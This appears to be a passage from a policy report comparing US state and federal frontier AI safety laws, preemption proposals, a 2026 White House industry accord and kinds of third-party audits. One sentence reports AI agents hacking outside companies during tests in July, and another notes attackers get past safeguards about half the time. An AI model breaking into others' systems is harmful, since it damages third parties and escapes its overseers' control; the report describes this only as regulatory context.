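A revenue test is easy to check and spares small companies, and the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. But revenue is probably a poor measure of who can build a dangerous model, even if it's probably a good measure of who can afford a compliance department. A company with low revenue that has trained a model above 10^26 operations isn't necessarily behind the frontier.

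### New York rewrites its own law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Besides the cost test for each model, the act had a cost test for companies. It applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025).

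The bill banned companies from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also required a yearly independent audit and protected employees who raised safety concerns. Its maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a replacement that was nearly identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). After a stalemate, she agreed to sign the legislature's version on condition that legislators amend it the following year. She signed it on 19 December 2025, and the amendments became law on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, which the New York State Senate published as S. 8828, repeals the original article and replaces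 it with a new one.

Besides the two cost tests and the coverage of distilled models, New York dropped the release ban, the audit and the employee protections, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* explains. It also lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's legislators did win several additions to California's text. A large frontier developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one, so New York should have more specific promises to enforce. Developers also have less time to report incidents than in California. Large developers pay for the new office in the Department of Financial Services that administers the law, and must file a statement with it identifying their main owners.

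Some of the amendments strengthened the bill. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to more than 50, so the law now covers smaller disasters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that the original also had stricter tests of causation, such as requiring that the harm be a probable consequence of what the developer did. The amendments removed those tests and added California's requirement to publish a report on each new model.

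### Illinois puts the audit back

Illinois started from California's text. In February 2026, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced an early version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It included "ILCompute", a public computing cluster modelled on the "CalCompute" cluster that SB 53 proposes. Another Illinois bill repeated parts of SB 53's preamble almost word for word.

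Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, combines California's and New York's laws but leaves out the computing cluster. It takes most of its definitions, its list of framework subjects and its whistleblower section from California, but omits California's rules on legal fees and the burden of proof. Its disclosure statement, fees and higher fines for repeat violations follow New York's law.

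Illinois copied New York's disclosure section closely, including what looks like a drafting mistake. New York penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a disclosure statement, but its law defines only large frontier *developers*. The same undefined term appears in the Illinois law.

Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit, which New York had dropped about three months earlier. Illinois also requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, and it lets them comply with the Act by following an equivalent federal rule if that rule also requires audits. California and New York allow this substitution only for incident reports.

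| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research is exempt | The same as California |
| Revenue test for the main duties | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | The same | The same |
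| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The same | The same |
| Framework | Describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | California's wording, plus a yearly audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
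| Who enforces it | Attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and writes rules | Attorney general; the state emergency management agency also receives reports |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

Summaries of these laws differ on the numbers. For instance, the Future of Privacy Forum gives New York's casualty threshold as 50 or more people, but the statute requires more than 50.

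### Compatibility, lobbying and agreement

New York and Illinois may have copied California because they wanted to make compliance easier for companies, because companies lobbied them to, or because they thought California's law was good.

New York's official reason for following California was compatibility. Hochul described the law as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Compatibility explains the shared definitions well, because if the two states defined a frontier model differently, a company could have to file reports on a model in one state and not in the other.

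But compatibility doesn't explain the smaller fines. A company faces no extra paperwork when New York's maximum is $10 million and California's is $1 million. It also doesn't explain why New York dropped its employee protections, since California has them and dropping them made the two laws less alike. New York's general employment law may cover some of the same people, which could be an innocent reason for removing the protections.

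Lobbying fits these changes better. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors complained that technology companies and investors had spent millions trying to defeat or weaken the bill. One of them, Senator Andrew Gounardes, told City & State New York that the industry had tried to write its own safety law. Sponsors have an obvious reason to blame lobbyists for what they lost, but Andrews, reporting for the privacy association IAPP, also linked the changes to industry pressure. Copying California can serve lobbyists as well as compatibility, because AI developers had already won significant changes to SB 53, according to City & State New York. A governor who wanted a lighter law could therefore copy California's and defend the choice as harmonisation.

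Some of the agreement was independent. New York's legislature chose safety plans and incident reports before SB 53 was law, and described them in its own terms. But it also drew on SB 1047, since its bill had the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. The California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. They may also have helped draft the other bills, which would explain some of the shared wording.

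In Illinois, the sponsors talked mostly about risk. Representative Daniel Didech compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which governments had made safer without banning them, according to the Daily Herald. Edly-Allen wanted safeguards in place before "a preventable catastrophe", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. This suggests that they agreed with the approach, but that alone doesn't usually lead people to write the same sentences. Making compliance easier doesn't fully explain the shared text either, because it wouldn't be a reason to include ILCompute, a public computing cluster in Illinois. The simplest explanation is that copying a finished bill saves work.

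Politicians had also invited the copying. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

### A national standard that no legislature passed

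Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a "de facto national compliance standard" because developers will operate their most advanced models in these states as well as everywhere else. Training a separate model for Illinois would make little sense, and a framework on a company's website is public in all 50 states.

A de facto national standard is still mostly a prediction, since only California's law has taken effect. The revenue test will also leave out some frontier developers. It may not take three states to set such a standard. Brice thought in 2024 that SB 1047 would have done so by itself. Newsom noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. A law in that state alone could therefore cover much of the industry.

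New York and Illinois make the standard stricter. The three laws do not conflict, so a company can comply with all of them by meeting the strictest version of each duty. It would write its framework in the detail New York requires, give its employees California's protections and hire an auditor as Illinois requires. This combination is the national standard, though no legislature passed it. It is more durable than a single law because a company that persuaded one state to repeal its statute would still have to comply with the other two.

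Even so, the combined penalties are lower than New York's original bill alone would have allowed. From 2028, a company that breaks a promise in a framework it uses in all three states could be fined up to $3 million in total for a first violation. For a repeat violation, the maximum would be $7 million ($1 million in California and $3 million in each of the other two states), compared with $30 million under New York's original bill.

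Critics of state regulation are partly right that even small differences create a patchwork. A large frontier developer will normally have to file 12 quarterly risk summaries a year instead of four, although it can probably send much the same text to each state. It must also renew its disclosure statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and pay fees in both. These are minor burdens for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Cooley thinks a single approach to compliance is feasible as long as companies keep track of the differences.

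I think the more serious risk is that identical words will come to mean different things. Three attorneys general will bring cases in three court systems, and New York's new office can add reporting requirements of its own. A company that writes a more detailed framework to satisfy New York also gives California's attorney general more promises to enforce. The company could avoid this by publishing a separate framework for each state, but that would make the standard less national than it looks.

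### Signed first, not written first

New York's amendment is a clear case of displacement, while Illinois added a layer to the two existing state laws.

The evidence for path dependence is better here than for the compute threshold alone. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act were real alternatives, and the outcome could have been different because New York's legislature finished first. If Hochul had signed its bill in the summer of 2025, the country's first frontier AI law would have included an audit, a release ban and fines of up to $30 million, and California would have had to decide whether to match it. Instead, Newsom signed first, and SB 53 became the text that Hochul could insist on. The first law shaped what followed because companies had an interest in matching laws and a finished draft was easy to reuse.

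However, SB 53 influenced the form of the later laws much more than their strictness. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act with Gounardes, told City & State New York that the final deal proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling". Illinois already had two matching laws to follow, and it kept their definitions but still required the audit. That supports Bores's view and makes it harder to believe that New York had to drop its own audit for compatibility.

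## United States federal policy: repeal, a new voluntary accord and the fight over state law

On 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October 2023, ending the first federal rules on frontier AI. This repeal is the strongest evidence against lock-in in the history of frontier AI rules. It took a day, while New York took 14 weeks to replace its frontier AI law.

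The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. Companies' main duty was to report their largest training runs and safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked the order. Companies had therefore made few changes to comply with the reporting duty, and Trump could end it without a vote in Congress.

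The repeal is good evidence about young executive orders but poor evidence about statutes, because the order was easy to undo. It had lasted less than 15 months, and increasing returns take time to build up. A president can also undo a predecessor's order with a signature, while repealing a statute takes a majority in both chambers of Congress.

Some of the order's effects outlasted it. Three states put its compute threshold of 10^26 operations into law, and the office that tested models for the government stayed open under another name.

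### The testing institute

The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to do the testing that Biden's order called for. It was part of NIST, the federal agency for technical standards. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mission was to be the industry's main contact in government, to look for specific national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. A month later, Trump's AI action plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), added the job of checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

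This is a clear case of conversion. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes CAISI as Lutnick's creation, though only its name and mission came from him. In June 2026 the centre was still working voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

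CAISI probably survived partly because, without it, a government that wanted to know how well a model could hack would have had to hire the staff and negotiate the agreements again. But CAISI isn't locked in. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have put the centre into statute. Under the draft, CAISI would have licensed auditors and received incident reports on a budget of $100 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Seven weeks later, the same two members introduced a narrower bill that gave both jobs to a new under secretary of commerce.

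### An order against state laws

An executive order can't override a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 therefore targeted state AI laws indirectly. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it judged onerous.

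Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to a related effort by the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator. Broadband Breakfast reported that the administration's campaign had stalled by June. The campaign didn't stop the frontier laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, California's SB 53 took effect on schedule, and Illinois passed its own law the following year.

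Informal pressure may have worked better, at least on Republicans. In Utah, state representative Doug Fiefia, a former Google employee, proposed a bill to make technology companies more open about how they protect consumers. The administration sent a one-line memo calling the bill "unfixable", and it never came to a vote, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). A White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it couldn't pass child safety protections.

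### Voluntary scrutiny before release

The administration changed its attitude to the most capable models in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for developers to share advanced models with the government before release, so that it can assess their cybersecurity and national security risks. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called the order a step in the right direction, but told CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, that the government also needed the power to block dangerous releases.

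Officials and companies worked out the details in private. The White House had sent the companies a draft of the standards for comment by 27 July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company is following it.

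The scheme is also less voluntary than it sounds. In June, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. It lifted the controls within weeks. Developers therefore have good reason to treat a request for early access almost as a licensing requirement, even though no statute requires a licence.

### The accord of September 2026

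On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Each company made four commitments:

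1. It will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
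4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive the reports.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign the accord, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had been among the first to sign the 2023 pledge.

The accord's one sentence on legislation says "it may make sense to codify these steps" at some later point, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The signatories add that they will carry out the steps whether or not a law requires them. The sentence doesn't commit anyone to supporting a bill, and Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), interprets it as declining to support legislation for now.

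The signatories set no dates in September. On 3 December, after the companies met a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force, the White House announced deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the January date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

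These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 pledge, but they cover only the early steps. A company could meet the December deadline by naming a team, signing a contract and announcing a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditor has no date by which to finish. There is also no deadline for fixing what the auditor finds. The minimum standards are internal, so each company can set its own. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the four commitments do not require anyone to publish the findings. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalty for missing a date.

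The clause committing the companies to meet regularly to set safety standards could cause them legal trouble, because agreements between rivals on how to run their businesses can violate competition law. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A statute would reduce this risk, because each company would then be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors. The signatories therefore have a selfish reason to want the accord codified.

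The accord adds to the 2023 pledges, which nobody withdrew. Companies made those earlier pledges before there were any statutes to copy. By the time they promised outside audits in September 2026, Illinois law already required such audits and a bill in Congress would have required them nationally, so the companies were at least partly promising what legislators had already started to demand.

### Floors and ceilings

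Federal law can preempt, or override, state law in two ways. The weaker form sets a minimum standard (a floor), and the stronger form also bars stricter state rules (a ceiling). Suppose Congress gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, as California does. New York allows only 72 hours. Under a floor, New York's shorter deadline would survive, and only state deadlines longer than 15 days would be overridden. Under a ceiling, New York's deadline would be overridden too.

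Applying a floor requires knowing which law is stricter, and that can be hard when the laws work differently. For example, the June 2026 draft counts each day of a violation separately, at up to $1 million a day, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* still suggests that the federal penalty may be weaker, because the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. The federal version looks stricter for a long breach, but a judge would have to settle the question.

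Congress has considered several kinds of preemption since 2025.

| Proposal | Effect on state law | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Ten-year pause on most state regulation of AI, later cut to five years in a compromise | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
| Attempt to attach preemption to the defence bill for fiscal 2026 | Federal rules would take priority over state AI laws | Failed |
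| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Three-year override of state laws on developing AI models | The sponsors split it into 11 bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Override of state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | In committee |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override of state AI laws | No published text |
| Reported rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Override of weaker state laws only | Trahan is still working on it |

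The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models and systems, without replacing those laws with federal safety rules. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, forced the vote that removed it.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the Great American AI Act, was much narrower. It covered only laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models and left states free to regulate how people use and sell AI. The line between development and use isn't always clear. A rule about what a chatbot may tell children concerns use, but a court might call it a rule about development if the company has to retrain the model to comply.

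The draft would have barred new state laws and stopped states from enforcing the ones they had, including the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Some coverage described it only as a bar on new laws. Trahan's office described the three states' frontier laws as "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it.

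A federal override of state law normally lasts until Congress repeals it, so its supporters benefit when Congress does nothing. The draft's override would end after three years, so inaction would favor the states, and anyone who wants to keep the freeze would have to win another vote. It isn't clear whether the draft's audit and transparency duties would also expire. Broadband Breakfast reports that they would lapse at the same time, whereas Trahan's official summary attaches the three-year limit only to preemption. If the duties lapsed too, Congress would have to choose between renewing the whole bargain and returning to state law.

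The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, kept the draft's safety rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's preemption clause as a bar on "new substantive obligations" from the states, but also names the three existing state laws as the clause's targets. It mentions no expiry date. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days.

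In the Senate, by contrast, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters reporting summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also let the government block the release of unsafe models, though companies could challenge its decisions in court. The senators hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

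In November, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act as a floor and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### State wording in the federal bills

The definitions show where the two House texts came from.

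| | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Company with the main duties | Revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year | The same | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, both over 36 months |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The same numbers, but not limited to one incident | The same as the states |
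| Changes to the safety framework | Publish within 30 days | The same | The same |
| Outside audit | Yearly, in Illinois only | Every six months | Yearly, with continuing assessment of the largest companies |

The thresholds of 50 deaths and $500 million are arbitrary, so two groups of drafters would be unlikely to choose both by chance. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also repeats wording from California's SB 53. It requires a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and its list of crimes that a model might commit without human oversight includes theft "by false pretense".

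The audit probably came from Illinois. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the June draft appeared soon after the Illinois legislature passed its bill and built on that bill's main new feature. The states therefore supplied much of the House bills' text. They seem to have influenced the Senate draft less, since none of the three state laws has a general duty of care or a power to block releases.

The House drafters copied the text but remained free to change it. Their June draft dropped the single-incident condition, so losses from unrelated incidents could have been counted together as a catastrophe. The July bill restored the condition. The drafters also replaced the $500 million revenue test after seven weeks. The new test is better because a start-up that has spent $1 billion on AI and earned $80 million would escape the main state duties but not the FRONTIER Act's.

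The bill handles compute worse than the rules it is modeled on, because an under secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but not lower it. The under secretary would have to consider more efficient algorithms, but these are a reason to lower the threshold, which only Congress could do.

### Does each state law make preemption harder?

Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption." This is a claim about increasing returns, meaning that each state law makes state regulation harder to displace.

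Overriding more state laws takes little extra legal work, because one sentence in a federal statute can override 50 as easily as three. Any extra difficulty has to be political. A state that has hired staff and won concessions from industry has more to lose, and its members of Congress may defend its law. California, New York and Illinois have six of the 100 senators and 95 of the 435 representatives. Blocking a bill by filibuster takes 41 senators, so if only senators from states with frontier laws opposed it, at least 21 states would need such laws.

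Support for overriding state AI laws has not depended reliably on whether a member of Congress comes from a state with a frontier AI law. In July 2025, 99 senators rejected the moratorium before any governor had signed such a law, though state laws on other AI subjects, such as deepfakes, probably added to the opposition. Two of the six sponsors of the June draft, Obernolte and Scott Peters, represent California, whose law the draft would have overridden.

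State laws also make a federal law easier in one respect, because they give Congress a text that large companies already know how to follow. If most states copied the same text, companies would save less from a federal override and might lobby less for it. Jung argued partly that state laws differ, which is true of state AI laws in general but much less true of the three frontier laws.

The proposals have nevertheless moved in the direction Jung predicted. In 2025 Congress considered overriding most state AI rules for ten years without imposing safety duties. The House authors then offered audits and binding safety duties in return for a narrower override, and by November one of them was reportedly prepared to let stricter state laws stand. State laws may have led supporters of preemption to make these concessions. But AI agents hacked outside companies during tests in July, and the Democrats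 won Congress in November, and either event could also explain the shift. Path dependence is plausible, but no one has yet separated its effect from theirs.

### For and against one federal rule

Supporters of preemption usually begin by objecting to differing state laws. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, told NPR that companies need certainty that only Congress can provide. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, warned of falling behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. This argument is weak so far for frontier developers, because three states have laws that apply to them and a company can comply with all three at once.

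A better argument is that the federal government can do things states can't. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists access to classified intelligence, expertise in biological and nuclear defence, and secure computing facilities. A state attorney general would struggle to judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon. Federal officials could make that judgement, and under the FRONTIER Act they could also suspend the model. But this is a reason to have a federal rule, and a federal floor would provide one while letting states require more.

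The case for a ceiling has to rest on fairness between states. Most leading AI companies are in California and sell the same models everywhere. If California decided to ban a kind of model, people in Ohio would probably lose it too, without having voted for anyone who made that decision. Under a floor, the strictest large state would often set the rule for the country. Voters elsewhere could reasonably prefer to leave such decisions to Congress.

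The best argument against a federal ceiling is that Congress might pass a law and then fail to update it. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling just as new harms were emerging. If models changed and Congress didn't respond, the federal rule would become outdated, and states could no longer compensate with their own laws. Some Republican state legislators share this worry. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, told NPR that she liked the idea of a strong federal law but wanted states to keep their powers until there was one.

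Enforcement could lapse as well. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue companies under the federal rules, which partly answers the objection. But under its section on auditors, a state's case would have to wait if the US attorney general later sued over the same violations. An administration that didn't want a strong result could file a case and pursue it slowly. The bill also gives companies a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, so if the override took effect at once, California's duty would end months before the federal one began.

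For frontier safety, a federal floor that states can exceed looks like the better choice at present. It would provide most of what federal capacity can offer, and complying with a few stricter state laws costs frontier AI companies little. The case for a floor would weaken if states began to impose duties that no company could meet at the same time.

### The next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. In June, the leaders of House Democrats' AI commission rejected the Obernolte–Trahan draft, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Trahan's move to a floor brings the bill closer to what many of its Democratic critics wanted. Unpassed bills expire with the current Congress,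 so she would have to reintroduce it.

Democrats haven't decided who will write AI legislation. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, left open the possibility of creating a special AI panel. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Investigations may come sooner than laws because they don't need the president's signature. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new cross-party caucus of more than two dozen House members also plans to help write AI bills and respond when AI systems malfunction.

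A federal floor, which would leave stricter state laws in force, would probably pass the House if Democrats stayed united. In the Senate it would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws and has praised the companies for policing themselves, so he might well veto it. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

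## Third-party audits: one word for several different duties

Illinois law, the White House accord and the main House bill on frontier AI all call for outside audits, and the EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluation. But these reviewers would do rather different jobs, so a company could pass one review and fail another.

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to put a filter on its model that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. An outsider could check up on this in three ways:

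- test the model, by trying to get weapons advice past the filter;
- audit compliance, by checking that the company switched the filter on when it had promised to; or
- audit internal controls, by checking that the company would notice if the filter broke, for instance by disabling it on a test copy and seeing whether anyone responds.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers still get past AI safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. A filter that weak would do badly in a serious test, but it would pass a compliance audit if the company had promised only to install a filter.

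None of these checks covers whether the promise was adequate to begin with. So far, only federal proposals would require a separate assessment of that.

### What each duty requires

The EU's code is mainly about testing. A company that signs it agrees to have qualified outsiders evaluate its most capable models. The company can skip this if it shows that a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. The AI Office receives the evaluators' reports along with the company's own.

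Illinois requires a compliance audit that includes a review of internal controls. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the Act, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. That section covers the safety framework, the reports on new models and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't define "internal controls", so one auditor might only interview the head of safety, while another might test controls such as alarms.

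The Illinois auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act contains no provision on access to staff or models, and no deadline for completing the audit. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

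The company redacts the report itself, on grounds such as trade secrets or public safety. Under the statute, the state gets only the redacted version, even if it asks for more, although National Law Review tells businesses that the state receives the full report. A bad report carries no penalty of its own, but the attorney general can fine a company for breaking its framework, and an auditor's signed description of a "material deviation" would be useful evidence.

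New York dropped its audit duty in the 2026 amendments, as Kilpatrick Townsend's *From Transparency to Oversight* had warned it might. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires a large developer to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risk and how far they were involved with each new model. The amended text contains no audit requirement, although WTOP reported in July 2026 that New York requires a single audit when a company first becomes large enough to be covered. The state AI office's power to add reporting duties probably doesn't extend to ordering an audit.

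The federal draft of June 2026 would have had licensed auditors visit large developers every six months. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the auditors would have checked whether a company followed its framework and whether its safeguards were adequate. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, separated the two checks. In the text from the US House of Representatives, every large developer would have a yearly compliance audit, in wording close to Illinois's, except that the auditor could also examine staff and systems. A licensed organisation would assess the adequacy of safeguards at least every six months, but only at companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months.

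After such an assessment, the company would have 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the assessor would have another seven to give an opinion on whether the response is enough. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. The bill sets daily fines for failing to hire an assessor or to report, but none for ignoring the assessor's advice. The under secretary could write regulations that make some corrections compulsory.

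The White House accord promises a controls audit. But the White House statement quoted by Reuters in December says the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which sounds more like continuous testing. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or method, so one company could meet its commitment by hiring accountants to review its procedures and another by hiring hackers to attack its models.

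In every case the company chooses the outsider and pays the bill. The other terms vary.

| | EU code | Illinois, from 2028 | FRONTIER Act, largest companies | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider examines | The model | Compliance and internal controls | Adequacy of safeguards | Internal controls |
| Access | Enough to test the model | Relevant materials | Unredacted records, staff and systems | No stated terms |
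| Standard | The company's risk criteria, which the AI Office can challenge | The Act and the company's own framework | Expected benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The company's own |
| Publication | A summary, where it helps to assess or reduce risk | A summary and a redacted report | The same, but officials can see the full report and review redactions | No duty to publish |
| After a bad result | The AI Office can require changes or fine the company | Possible fine for breaking the framework | Written response, second opinion, possible suspension | The board committee sees that the company fixes the problem |

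### A weak threshold that the company respects

In its framework, a hypothetical company promises extra safeguards only if at least 80% of untrained people can complete a laboratory task with its model's help. The task is a harmless stand-in for making a dangerous virus. In the trial, 40% succeed with the model and 5% without it. The model makes success eight times as likely, but 40% is well below the threshold, so the company releases the model without extra safeguards. It ran the trial on time and reported the figures accurately.

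An Illinois auditor would have to report that this company complied, because it set a threshold, tested against it and did what it had promised. The Act lets the auditor recommend only improvements that help ensure compliance, so the auditor couldn't recommend a higher standard. The accord's auditor would probably find nothing wrong either, because a safeguard meant to start at 80% is working as intended when it stays off at 40%.

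The Illinois law still leaves two ways for the problem to become known. The company must publish a summary of its test results, so outside scientists could see the 40% figure and object. And if the company had told the public that its model gave no meaningful help with such work, the auditor could report that claim as a breach of the ban on misleading statements.

Under the EU's code, an outside evaluator who tested for this risk would find the eightfold increase whatever threshold the company had chosen. The company would still apply its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office could reject them because the AI Act requires the company to reduce systemic risks. That would require someone at the office to read the report closely and be willing to argue about it.

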